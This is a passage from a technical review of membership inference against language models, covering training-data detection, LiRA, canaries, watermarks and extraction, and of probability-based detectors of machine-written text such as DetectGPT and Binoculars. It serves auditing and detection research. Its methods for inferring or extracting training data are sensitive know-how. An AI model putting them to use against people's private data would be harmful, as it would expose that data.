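The first term is the drop in the token's surprisal relative to the references, and the second measures how far the whole prediction has moved. In tests, a text's average score did not correlate strongly with the score of its private tokens, such as phone numbers and passport numbers. In the texts with the highest overall scores, the model had mainly memorised harmless words. Token scores are therefore more useful than a single result for the whole document when checking a model for leaks of personal data.

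*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model with its base only at the positions where the fine-tuned model's first choice is wrong. Where it is right, both models usually give the token a high probability, so comparing them reveals little. *Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) instead fits a regression to the likelihoods of all the tokens to learn which positions matter. On 1,650 WikiMIA texts, it beat ReCaLL on all five models, where ReCaLL scored between 0.77 and 0.87. But a supervised method needs labelled examples, and it will learn any difference between the texts that were in the training data and those that weren't, including their dates.

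When a closed model's probabilities aren't available, membership tests have to rely on text sampled from the model. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) estimates each word's probability from repeated continuations, then compares the text's likelihood after a prefix of texts from the training data with its likelihood after a prefix of texts from outside it. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) doesn't use probabilities. It has the model continue the beginning of a text and measures how many word sequences from the true ending appear in the continuations.

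Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, go further and train the model to reconstruct the candidates. Reinforcement learning rewards continuations that resemble the true ending or one of several decoys from other texts. The assumption is that weights hold traces of training data that ordinary output doesn't show, so members should become easier to reconstruct than non-members. The AUROCs of the stronger version, ADRA+, were:

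| Benchmark and model | ADRA+ | Sampling without training | Loss | Min-K%++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, Llama 2 7B | 0.784 | 0.736 | 0.606 | 0.596 |
| WikiMIA 2024 Hard, Qwen2 7B | 0.606 | 0.543 | 0.457 | 0.506 |
| Research papers, OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 0.924 | 0.815 | 0.711 | 0.374 |

Even ADRA+ is only modestly better than guessing on WikiMIA 2024 Hard, which uses earlier and later versions of Wikipedia articles to reduce differences in subject and date. The non-members among the research papers are more recent than the members, so the score of 0.924 may partly reflect this difference in date. The method also requires access to the model's weights and a separate training run, so outsiders can't use it on most closed models.

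## How well does training-data detection hold up in controlled tests?

Most of the high scores for training-data detection come from benchmarks such as WikiMIA, in which the texts from the training data are older than the texts from outside it. A detector can do well just by telling old text from new.

### Guessing membership without the model

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built classifiers that did not use a language model. On WikiMIA, their simplest rule extracted the dates in a text and classified it as a member of the training data if the latest date was before 2023. This identified 52% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%, while the best published method with access to a model, Min-K%++, identified 43%. A classifier that used only which words appeared in a text identified 95%.

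They repeated the exercise on seven other datasets, sometimes with a list of rare words and phrases that were more common in members. They trained these classifiers on part of each dataset and tested them on the rest:

| Dataset | Measure | Best published, with a model | Without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members caught at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
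| Temporal Wikipedia | AUROC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUROC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one later month | Members caught at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | Members caught at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | Members caught at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg books | Members caught at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

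BookMIA is the books benchmark on which Shi and colleagues tested GPT-3. For the larger arXiv dataset, checking whether a paper cited anything from 2022 or later was enough. Papers differ even between neighbouring months. Those from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a label for one conference's submissions.

The blind classifiers learned from labelled examples of each dataset, an advantage that methods like Min-K% lack, so the table doesn't show that Min-K% is useless. But a high score on these datasets isn't evidence of a membership signal, because a classifier can get the same score without access to the model.

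Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reached the same conclusion with a word-based classifier on six datasets used in more than ten papers. They trace the problem to a lack of randomisation. Researchers who tested membership inference on smaller models usually chose the training examples at random, so nothing else about an example could reveal whether it was a member. Researchers testing released language models have instead had to guess afterwards which texts were members.

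Researchers still use the flawed datasets, partly for lack of alternatives. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* acknowledges the date problem in WikiMIA but uses the dataset anyway, because few benchmarks work for closed models with unknown training data. The paper's new test for fine-tuning data may have a similar flaw. The members come from instruction datasets that the developers of the TÜLU models selected, and the non-members come from datasets they rejected, so the two groups differ in source.

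### Members and non-members from the same collection

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, created MIMIR to avoid the date problem. They took its members from the Pile's training set and its non-members from a test set that the Pile's creators had held back, and cut each text to at most 200 words. These are some of the AUROCs for the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates:

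| Source | Loss | Min-K% | Ratio to compressed size | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.517 | 0.524 | 0.579 |
| General web pages | 0.516 | 0.521 | 0.517 | 0.582 |
| arXiv papers | 0.527 | 0.530 | 0.521 | 0.555 |
| GitHub code | 0.678 | 0.683 | 0.690 | 0.559 |
| Whole Pile | 0.513 | 0.521 | 0.515 | 0.558 |

Outside GitHub, no method exceeded 0.6 on any source at any model size. The reference-model method usually did best, but Duan and colleagues had chosen its reference model after most of the alternatives did poorly. Web datasets overlap even when they are collected independently, so a candidate reference model has often trained on many of the same texts as the target model.

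Their first explanation is that a large model is trained on a huge amount of text, most of it only about once. To test this, they attacked saved versions of Pythia from different points in training. Performance rose over the first few thousand steps, then generally declined as the model trained on more data. They also attacked models from another family that had made different numbers of passes through their data, and AUROC rose roughly linearly with the number of passes.

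Duan and colleagues' second explanation is that non-members often share text with the training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in a Wikipedia non-member also appeared somewhere in the training data, compared with 39.3% for arXiv papers and 76.9% for GitHub code. A model can therefore have trained on much of a document's text even if the document itself wasn't in the training data. When they kept only non-members with little overlap, the methods separated members from non-members better.

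That second result is hard to interpret because documents that share few phrases with the training data are also unusual. Selecting for low overlap therefore reintroduces a difference between the groups that is unrelated to membership, and Meeus and colleagues warn that even removing duplicates from MIMIR may have done this. GitHub doesn't fit the explanation well either, since it had the most overlap of the sources in the table and the highest AUROCs.

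### Thousands of reference models

Near-chance results could mean that training leaves little trace, or that the methods are too weak to find it. The strongest methods need reference models trained for the purpose. The best known is the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, introduced. The attacker trains many models of the target's design on random subsets of similar data, so that some saw the text $x$ and some didn't. The attacker then fits one distribution to the losses of each group and compares the target's loss $s$ with both:

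$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(s)}{p_{\text{out}}(s)}$$

Suppose the loss on a text averages 3.0 for models that saw it and 3.1 for models that didn't, and both sets of losses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the target model's loss is 3.0, the likelihood ratio is about 1.65, which is only slight evidence of membership. If every text behaved like this, the attack would have an AUROC of 0.76, but a cut-off that flags 1% of non-members would catch only 9% of members. Carlini, Chien and colleagues therefore argue for reporting the share of members caught at a very low false-positive rate. By that measure, LiRA was ten times as powerful as earlier attacks.

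*Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* applied LiRA to language models with the GPT-2 architecture and 10 million to 1 billion parameters. This required training more than 4,000 models. Each was trained on a random half of a fixed collection of web text, so membership was random. Most attacks used 128 reference models.

When models were trained for one pass on an amount of data suited to their size, which is close to normal practice, the attack's AUROC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. Doubling the number of reference models in each group from 128 to 256 improved the AUROC by only 0.2%. The attack did better under less typical conditions. Training a 140-million-parameter model for ten passes on the same data raised the AUROC from 0.573 to 0.797.

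These figures are a reasonable guide to what weaker methods could achieve on similar models, but they are less informative about today's largest models, which are hundreds of times bigger and whose developers often repeat high-quality data during training.

The same paper also tested whether decisions about individual texts are stable. It retrained a 302-million-parameter model 127 times on the same data, changing only the random seed that sets the order of the data, and attacked each version with the same reference models. If a share $p$ of the versions leads to the verdict "member", two randomly chosen versions disagree with probability

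$$\text{flip rate} \approx 2p(1-p)$$

which is 0 when the verdict never changes and 0.5 when it is a coin flip. The AUROC hardly varied between versions, at 0.752 ± 0.007. But at a false-positive rate of 2%, the verdicts for 18% of members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips. For 40% of members, including those, two versions disagreed at least 40% of the time.

An unstable verdict can still be useful. Suppose a test flags a text for half of the models that trained on it and for 2% of the models that didn't. A flag is then 25 times as likely if the model trained on the text. But that calculation requires the false-positive rate for this particular text, and the 2% is an average over many texts. The absence of a flag is only weak evidence that the model didn't train on the text.

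### One exposure in an official training run

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, October 2026) reports the most realistic controlled test so far. The researchers used OLMo 2 1B, a model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and its order. They reran the last 50 billion tokens of the training that precedes post-training and inserted some documents of their own.

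The researchers matched the documents in 7,814 pairs by source, length and how well the model could predict their text beforehand. They flipped a coin to choose which document of each pair to insert. The institute's original run served as the comparison, since its training data was identical except at the replaced positions. The main results cover 4,832 pairs of arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts that were new to the model and used once in training.

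One exposure lowered a document's surprisal by 0.022 nats per token relative to its partner, which reduces perplexity by about 2%. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, so training clearly left a trace. How much of it a detector could find depended on the model available for comparison:

| Score | Comparison model | AUROC | Members caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
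| Likelihood ratio | Twin | 0.767 | 3.8% |
| Likelihood ratio | Same recipe and data, different order | 0.745 | 3.7% |
| Likelihood ratio | Published version from before this stage | 0.603 | 1.3% |
| Excess surprisal, sign reversed | None | 0.566 | 1.6% |
| Min-K%++ | None | 0.559 | 1.5% |
| Min-K% | None | 0.527 | 1.3% |
| Loss | None | 0.519 | 1.4% |

Scores computed without a comparison model lose nearly all their ability to distinguish members of the training data from non-members when the two groups are equally hard to predict. Subtracting entropy helped slightly. Excess surprisal did slightly better than Min-K%++, but the difference was within the margin of error.

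Even the twin model, which no real investigator would have, identified fewer than 4% of the training-set members. The effect of training varied a lot between documents, with a standard deviation of 0.031 nats around the mean of 0.022. Training on some documents also made similar ones more predictable. ArXiv papers that neither model had trained on became 0.042 nats per token more predictable, almost twice the 0.023 gain from training on a paper itself.

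This spillover pushes up the scores of arXiv non-members, so a single cut-off for all sources has to be strict enough for arXiv. With a separate cut-off for each source, the likelihood ratio caught 16.5% of members overall, but the rate was 52% for StackExchange posts and only 5.5% for full arXiv papers. Dividing each document's score by an estimate of its random variation across tokens raised the overall figure to 31.4%. Short, formulaic texts can therefore be detected even if the model trained on them only once, provided the test uses a close comparison model and non-members of the same kind.

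### From a ranking to an accusation

A detector might catch 3.8% of members (documents that were in the training data) at a 1% false-positive rate. If only 0.2% of the documents tested are members, more than 99% of the documents it flags are false positives. If half are members, the figure is about 21%. Banaei and colleagues therefore suggest that anyone making claims about single documents should report both the share of members caught at a low false-positive rate and the share of flags that would be correct at a stated frequency of members.

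Baidoo and Diboo (November 2026) argue in *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* that accuracy and AUROC are fundamentally insufficient for evaluating these attacks. One of their reasons is that the average difference in loss between texts that were in the training data and texts that weren't can be tiny even when a few memorised texts, such as rare sensitive strings, differ enormously, so the average can hide a serious privacy leak. They call for a shared benchmark that uses several measures and treats different model designs separately.

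The point about AUROC is sound, though Carlini, Chien and colleagues had made much of the same point five years earlier. The new paper is a review centred on four studies and adds no experiment that compares the measures. It also wrongly describes the study with 4,000 models as relying on data collected after the fact, although that study assigned its texts at random. The controlled experiments are better evidence than the review against relying on AUROC alone.

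### Repeated text and fine-tuning data

Repetition makes detection much easier. Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers several times and found that the average effect grew in proportion to the number of copies, up to 32. At a 1% false-positive rate, comparison with the twin detected 6% of papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. These percentages are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level, but the trend is clear. Repetition therefore favours detection of famous works, which appear on many websites.

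Later training weakens the trace a document leaves in the model. Documents inserted near the start of the run kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end, compared with 82% for those inserted near the end. The final effects were about equal, though, because the learning rate fell steadily and the early documents had a larger effect to begin with. After the full official post-training recipe, the average effect was still 89% of its earlier size, but the AUROC had fallen from 0.767 to 0.697.

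Fine-tuning is also a favourable setting for detection because the dataset is small and the model usually trains on it several times, but not every detector benefits. *No Memorization, No Detection* (Sela, 2026) tested CDD, a method that needs only the model's output text. CDD samples 50 answers to the same question and measures how many are nearly identical to the model's most likely answer, on the theory that a model that has memorised the solution will keep repeating it.

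Sela fine-tuned small Pythia models on school mathematics problems and mixed in 100 problems from a separate group, in 1, 5 or 10 copies each. The task was to tell these from 100 problems that the model had not seen. Some runs updated all the parameters, while others used LoRA, a cheaper technique that trains a small set of added parameters. The table shows accuracy for the largest model, with 410 million parameters, after three passes through the data:

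| Fine-tuning | CDD, 1 copy | CDD, 10 copies | Perplexity, 1 copy | Perplexity, 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, 0.2% of parameters | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| LoRA, 6% of parameters | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| All parameters | 0.50 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the smallest LoRA setting, the model learned from the leaked problems but still varied its answers, so CDD missed the contamination. No change to CDD's settings fixed this. Perplexity still detected the contamination, because it doesn't depend on the model reproducing the text. But its result of 0.58 is weak evidence, because Sela chose the cut-offs on the same problems used for testing, which lifts the result slightly above 0.5 even if perplexity is useless for detection.

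Someone checking a closed model for leaked exam questions usually has to rely on methods like CDD. If such a method finds nothing, the questions may still have been in the training data. All of Sela's models were small, and larger ones memorise more readily, so these methods may miss fewer leaked questions in larger models.

### Pooling evidence over a collection

A weak signal becomes a strong one if it points the same way in many documents. Suppose an investigator has pairs of documents, one suspected member and one matched non-member in each, and tests whether the suspected members gained more on average. If $d$ is the mean difference divided by its standard deviation, the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detection, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, is roughly

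$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{d}\right)^2$$

Banaei and colleagues measured $d = 0.71$ with the twin, so 13 pairs are enough. The test needs 14 pairs with a model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with the published version from before the final stage. In an unpaired test, the AUROC rose from 0.767 for single documents to 0.990 for the average scores of groups of 20. Detection is therefore much more reliable for a newspaper with thousands of articles than for a writer with one essay.

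More text from the same document helps much less. For long arXiv papers, the AUROC rose from 0.587 with the first 16 tokens to 0.726 with the first 4,096, and the rest of the paper added almost nothing. Beyond that length, the main uncertainty is how much training affected this document compared with others, which more text doesn't reduce.

Pooling also magnifies any bias. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers with StackExchange text, none of which the model had seen, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. The model had seen other arXiv papers, and their influence on the result doesn't average out, so a larger collection makes the wrong answer more certain.

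### What would prove that a model trained on a text

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that a membership score can't settle a dispute between, say, an author and an AI company. The author has to show that the score would be very unlikely if the company hadn't used the text. For a text $x$ and a model $f$, the relevant false-positive rate is

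$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \text{ trained without } x}\bigl[\text{the test flags } x\bigr]$$

The probability is over different ways the training could have gone, with the text held fixed. Estimating it directly means training the model many times without the text. The author can't do this because they don't know the rest of the training data and couldn't afford the training runs.

The false-positive rate for a disputed text is usually estimated by running the test on other texts that the model can't have seen, but the rate for those texts may be different. If half of all models trained without the disputed text would assign it a low loss by chance, while every other unseen text always gets a high loss, trials on the other texts would suggest a false-positive rate of zero, when the rate for the disputed text is 50%.

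Choosing very similar non-members reduces the problem but limits the test. For example, researchers can compare papers from the month before a model's cut-off date with papers from the month after. But if the developer last collected papers from that source a year earlier, none of the suspected members were in the training data. The comparison also doesn't work for older texts, because no equally similar non-members exist for them.

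Another proposal is to compare a published work with unpublished drafts. Zhang, Das and colleagues object with a thought experiment. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but on none of the novels would still assign a higher probability to the text about Harry Potter than to the same text with the other name, because Wikipedia contains a lot about Harry Potter. Publishing a work changes what other people write, so a model can learn about a book it never trained on. The spillover measured in OLMo 2 is a related effect.

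In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that attacks often flag examples that were not in the training data but closely resemble one that was. They describe how a company accused in court could discredit an auditor's evidence by showing how often the attack fails on similar examples. Duan and colleagues found the opposite error in language models, where changing a few words of a training example made attacks confidently classify it as absent from the training data. Because of these errors, the scores don't measure what a court would want to know about near-copies.

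The argument is strongest for a single text and a closed model. It is compatible with a score being useful evidence, for example for deciding which texts to investigate further. Banaei and colleagues could measure false positives properly because they controlled the coin flips and had a twin. The developer of a closed model could in principle do the same, but the author of a disputed text can't.

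Zhang, Das and colleagues recommend three alternatives. An author can plant a canary, a random string chosen before publication. A news site might add a random nine-digit number to each article, in code that readers don't see. Later, someone computes the model's surprisal on the real number and on the other possible numbers and ranks them. A model that never trained on the article has no reason to favour the real one, so if there are $|\mathcal{X}|$ possible numbers,

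$$\Pr\bigl[\text{the real number is among the } k \text{ least surprising}\bigr] \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

A canary is a randomly chosen string hidden in a text before publication. If a test flags a model only when its loss on the canary ranks among the lowest 1% of its losses on all the strings that could have been chosen, the false-positive rate is at most 1%, and nobody has to retrain the model. This guarantee requires that the choice was truly random and that nobody copied the canary elsewhere. The test can still miss text that was used in training, since a developer may strip out hidden code, and a string seen once may leave too little trace. It also can't be used on anything already published without a canary.

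A watermark spreads the random choice throughout the text. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the author's software favours green ones when it generates or rewords the text. A model trained on enough of this text learns to produce green tokens more often. In one illustration, a passage expected to contain about 9 green tokens has 28, a count that would occur by chance about 7 times in 100 trillion. Zhang, Das and colleagues report that detection can work when only 5% of the training text is watermarked.

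For text already in circulation, the remaining option is extraction, which plaintiffs in several lawsuits have used. Coincidence is not a plausible explanation if a short prompt makes a model reproduce a distinctive passage word for word, provided the passage is at least about 50 tokens long, hard to predict and absent from the prompt. Extraction shows only that the model trained on those words, which may have come from someone else quoting the text. It can also identify different texts than a membership score does. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* found no correlation between how well LiRA detected a text and how easily the model could be made to reproduce it.

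## How do probability-based detectors recognise machine-written text?

When a model predicts a text unusually well, it may have trained on that text, or a similar model may have written it. Detectors of machine-written text rely on the second possibility. Most of the detectors below need no labelled examples, only a cut-off and a language model to compute probabilities.

### Why sampled text tends to be more probable

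Sampling alone explains less of the difference between human and machine text than one might expect. Text that a model samples at temperature 1 has zero excess surprisal on average. Human text does too if the model is calibrated on it, so it stands out only where the model fits it badly.

The usual sampling settings, such as a lower temperature, widen the gap. Top-k sampling draws only from the $k$ most likely tokens, and top-p sampling only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to $p$. Suppose $p$ is 0.9 and the excluded tokens hold 10% of the probability at every position. If the model is calibrated, a human text of 200 tokens contains about 20 of these excluded tokens, while a text from top-p sampling contains none. Plain sampling would produce a 200-token text without any of them less than once in a billion texts.

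*Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) measured how much sampling settings affect detection, using five open models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters and three kinds of text. Classifying text by its mean log-probability gave an average AUROC of 0.87 with default sampling, 0.93 with top-p sampling at 0.96, 0.98 at temperature 0.8 and 0.997 at temperature 0.6.

Post-training sharpens the probabilities, which probably widens the gap further. Bao and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 0.87 on text from GPT-3 and 0.96 on text from ChatGPT, and they suggest post-training as the reason for the difference. Running ChatGPT at temperature 0.8 may also have contributed.

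### Cut-offs on likelihood, rank and entropy

The oldest detectors average one number over the tokens of a text. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, compared four of them. Five open models continued the first 30 tokens of news articles, Wikipedia paragraphs and stories, and each model then scored its own continuations and the human originals. The AUROCs, averaged over the five models, were:

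| Score | Sign of machine text | News | Wikipedia | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | High | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Mean rank | Low | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Mean log-rank | Low | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Mean entropy | High | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

Log-rank did better than rank. Entropy was the weakest score, and its direction depended on the genre, as in Su and colleagues' tests.

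Su and colleagues' *DetectLLM* combines two of these scores by dividing the total surprisal by the total log-rank:

$$\text{LRR}(x) = \frac{-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\sum_t \log r_t}$$

where $r_t$ is the rank of token $t$. *C-ReD* (2026) explains that machine-written text has high probabilities but even more strongly concentrated ranks. The denominator therefore shrinks more than the numerator, and a high ratio suggests a machine.

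All of these scores depend on a text's subject as well as on whether a machine wrote it, so a predictable subject can make human writing look machine-written. A person's thank-you note can be more probable than a machine's story about an astronaut. Later methods try to correct for this by estimating how probable a text on that subject should be.

### DetectGPT: comparison with rewritten versions

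DetectGPT compares a passage with slightly altered copies of itself. Mitchell and colleagues' procedure has four steps:

1. Blank out random two-word spans until 15% of the words are missing.
2. Have T5, a model trained to fill gaps in text, write replacements. Repeat this to get 100 different versions.
3. Compute the log-probability of the original and of every version under the model suspected of writing the passage.
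4. Subtract the versions' average from the original's log-probability, and divide by the standard deviation of the versions.

The difference in the last step is

$$d(x) = \log p(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\bigl[\log p(\tilde{x})\bigr]$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is a rewritten version. A large positive value suggests that the model wrote the passage. For human text the rewrites may be more or less probable than the original, so $d$ should be close to zero.

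The idea behind this is curvature. If a passage sits near a local peak of the log-probability, small steps in any direction lead downhill. Mitchell and colleagues imagine a continuous space of meanings in which each rewrite is a small random step. If steps in opposite directions are equally likely, then

$$d(x) \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\bigl(\nabla^2 \log p(x)\bigr)$$

The right-hand side adds up the second derivatives of the log-probability, which are negative at a peak. Detection works only if the rewrites are sensible, because random replacement words would lower the probability of any text, including text written by a person. Larger versions of T5 gave better detection, and random words gave poor results.

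Curvature is an analogy here, because text is not continuous and a model's samples usually aren't its most probable texts. The effect is simpler to explain with cross-entropy. The original tokens of a machine-written passage came from the scoring model's distribution, while the replacements come from T5's, so the replacements usually fit the scoring model less well. In a human passage, neither the original words nor the replacements came from the scoring model.

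On the same data as the table above, DetectGPT had AUROCs of 0.97 on news, 0.92 on Wikipedia and 0.97 on stories. It beat the best simple score by the most on news, where that score had an AUROC of 0.87, and by almost nothing on stories.

DetectGPT takes a lot of computing time. Its accuracy kept improving up to about 100 rewrites, so each passage needs 100 runs of T5 and 101 scorings. It also works best when the scoring model is the one that wrote the text, but outsiders can't score text with most closed models.

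### Fast-DetectGPT: excess surprisal, standardised

Bao and colleagues replaced the rewrites with the alternatives that the model already computes. At each position, they keep the preceding text as it is and compute the mean and variance of a sampled token's log-probability, which Min-K%++ also uses to detect training data:

$$\mu_t = \sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v) = -H_t, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = \sum_v p_t(v)\log^2 p_t(v) - \mu_t^2$$

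The alternatives at different positions are independent, because the preceding text never changes, so the means and variances add up over the passage. The score is the passage's log-probability minus the total mean, divided by the total standard deviation:

$$F(x) = \frac{\sum_t \bigl(\log p_t(x_t) - \mu_t\bigr)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}} = \frac{-\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

The numerator is the total excess surprisal with its sign reversed, so a high score suggests that a machine wrote the text. Min-K%++ standardises each token separately instead of the whole passage.

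Subtracting entropy removes part of the variation between contexts. In news articles that ChatGPT wrote, it reduced the standard deviation of the token log-probabilities from 2.19 to 1.63. Entropy can therefore be a valuable correction even if it is nearly useless as a detector. Bao and colleagues attribute most of their improvement over DetectGPT to this numerator and only a small part to dividing by the standard deviation.

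The score also grows with the length of the text. If the tokens average 0.3 bits less surprisal than expected and the standard deviation per token is 2 bits, the score is 1.5 for 100 tokens and 3 for 400.

Bao and colleagues report scores of around 3 for machine-written passages and around 0 for human ones. A calibrated model should score human text around 0. If the same model writes and scores the text, plain sampling at temperature 1 gives an expected numerator of zero, so a score of 3 must have another cause, such as truncated sampling, a lower temperature or a different scoring model. By this reasoning, Fast-DetectGPT mostly detects how systems sample and how post-training has shaped them.

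The method needs one pass through the model. On the same news articles, it took 233 seconds while DetectGPT took about 22 hours, which makes it 340 times as fast. It can also use one model to supply the alternatives and another to score them, in which case $-\mu_t$ becomes a cross-entropy.

The next table gives AUROCs from Bao and colleagues' tests. In the first column, the model that wrote the text also scored it. ChatGPT's and GPT-4's probabilities were not available, so GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, scored their texts. Those texts include biomedical answers in place of Wikipedia paragraphs.

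| Score | Five open models | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | 0.868 | 0.936 | 0.821 |
| Mean log-rank | 0.899 | 0.931 | 0.809 |
| Mean entropy (high means machine) | 0.505 | 0.266 | 0.379 |
| LRR | 0.930 | 0.852 | 0.710 |
| DetectGPT | 0.955 | 0.822 | 0.623 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.989 | 0.962 | 0.906 |

When a substitute model did the scoring, DetectGPT performed worse than plain log-probability. Fast-DetectGPT was still the best, and it caught 87% of ChatGPT's stories at a false-positive rate of 1%. These results are from 2023, and newer machine text can be much harder to detect.

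### Binoculars: perplexity divided by cross-perplexity

People checking a text usually don't have the prompt that produced it. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call the resulting difficulty the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara astrophysicist. The reply was natural given the request, but without the request its perplexity was well above the average for human text, so a perplexity detector would have classified it as human-written.

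Their score divides the text's surprisal by the surprisal to expect from a machine at the same positions. It uses two closely related models, Falcon-7B and its post-trained version, Falcon-7B-Instruct. As *CrisisFake* (2026) describes the method, one model is the performer, with distribution $q_t$, and the other is the observer, with distribution $p_t$:

$$B(x) = \frac{-\sum_t \log q_t(x_t)}{-\sum_t \sum_v p_t(v)\log q_t(v)}$$

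The numerator is the total surprisal of the text under the performer, here Falcon-7B-Instruct. The denominator is the total cross-entropy, the expected surprisal under the performer of tokens sampled from the observer's predictions at each position. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text. The two-model version of Fast-DetectGPT uses the same two quantities but takes their difference. If the observer and performer were the same model, the ratio would be surprisal divided by entropy.

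The capybara text had a log-perplexity of 2.20 and a ratio of 0.73, which implies a log cross-perplexity of about 3.0. The text was surprising, but a machine's choices in the same places would have been even more surprising. The ratio was below the cut-off of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly classified the text as machine-written.

The correction is only partial, because neither model receives the prompt. The denominator is high where the models are uncertain about what comes next. When an odd word appears where they were confident, only the numerator rises. Once "capybara" is in the text, though, both models can use it to predict the rest.

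When Hans and colleagues allowed one false alarm per 10,000 human texts, Binoculars detected more than 90% of ChatGPT's news articles, stories and student essays without having been tuned on ChatGPT's output. With a single cut-off for all sources, it also recognised 92% of GPT-3's answers and 90% of GPT-4's in a large collection of varied tasks. The method can use models other than Falcon, and *SPADE* (2026) also runs it with pairs from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families.

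### One sentence under six scores

An invented example shows how the scores can disagree. A machine, asked for a story about an animal astronomer, writes "The capybara polished its telescope". Suppose each word is one token and scoring starts after "The", with surprisal and entropy in bits:

| Token | Surprisal | Entropy | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| capybara | 12 | 9 | 2,048 |
| polished | 6 | 8 | 16 |
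| its | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| telescope | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 24 | 28 | |

A person writes "Thank you for your candour". After "Thank", each of the next three tokens is the model's first choice, but "candour" ranks 256th and has a surprisal of 10 bits. The four tokens have a total surprisal of 12 bits and a total entropy of 9 bits.

Suppose also that the rewritten versions have an average total surprisal of 32 bits for the machine's sentence and 11 for the person's, that the total cross-entropies are 30 and 10 bits, and that every standard deviation is 4 bits. The scores are then:

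| Score | Machine's sentence | Person's sentence | Which looks more machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | −6.0 | −3.0 | The person's |
| Mean log-rank (base 2) | 4.5 | 2.0 | The person's |
| Mean entropy (high means machine) | 7.0 | 2.25 | The machine's |
| DetectGPT | +2.0 | −0.25 | The machine's |
| Fast-DetectGPT | +1.0 | −0.75 | The machine's |
| Binoculars (low means machine) | 0.80 | 1.20 | The machine's |

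Log-probability and log-rank get the order wrong because the machine's subject is odd and the person's phrase is common. Entropy gets it right by luck, since a machine's thank-you note would also have low entropy. The last three scores get it right because most of the machine's words were likely for their positions, while the person ended on an unlikely one. Real detectors need far more than four tokens.

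### How much the token scores fluctuate

Two texts can have the same average log-probability but differ in how it varies. A person's text may be mostly predictable with a few sharp drops, while a machine's stays at a moderate level throughout. Luo, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection*, explain the difference by dividing the tokens at each position into a likely head and an unlikely tail. If a share $\gamma$ of a text's tokens comes from the tail, the variance of its log-probabilities is

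$$\sigma^2 = (1-\gamma)\,\sigma_{\text{head}}^2 + \gamma\,\sigma_{\text{tail}}^2 + \gamma(1-\gamma)\,(\mu_{\text{tail}} - \mu_{\text{head}})^2$$

For example, suppose head tokens have a mean log-probability of −1 and a variance of 1, and tail tokens have a mean of −7 and a variance of 4. Text by a person who uses tail tokens 15% of the time then has a variance of about 6.0, compared with 3.9 for text by a machine that uses them 8% of the time. Luo and colleagues found that people generally used tail tokens more often than machines did, even when the scoring model was not the one that wrote the machine text. The gap was smaller for news than for stories and online answers.

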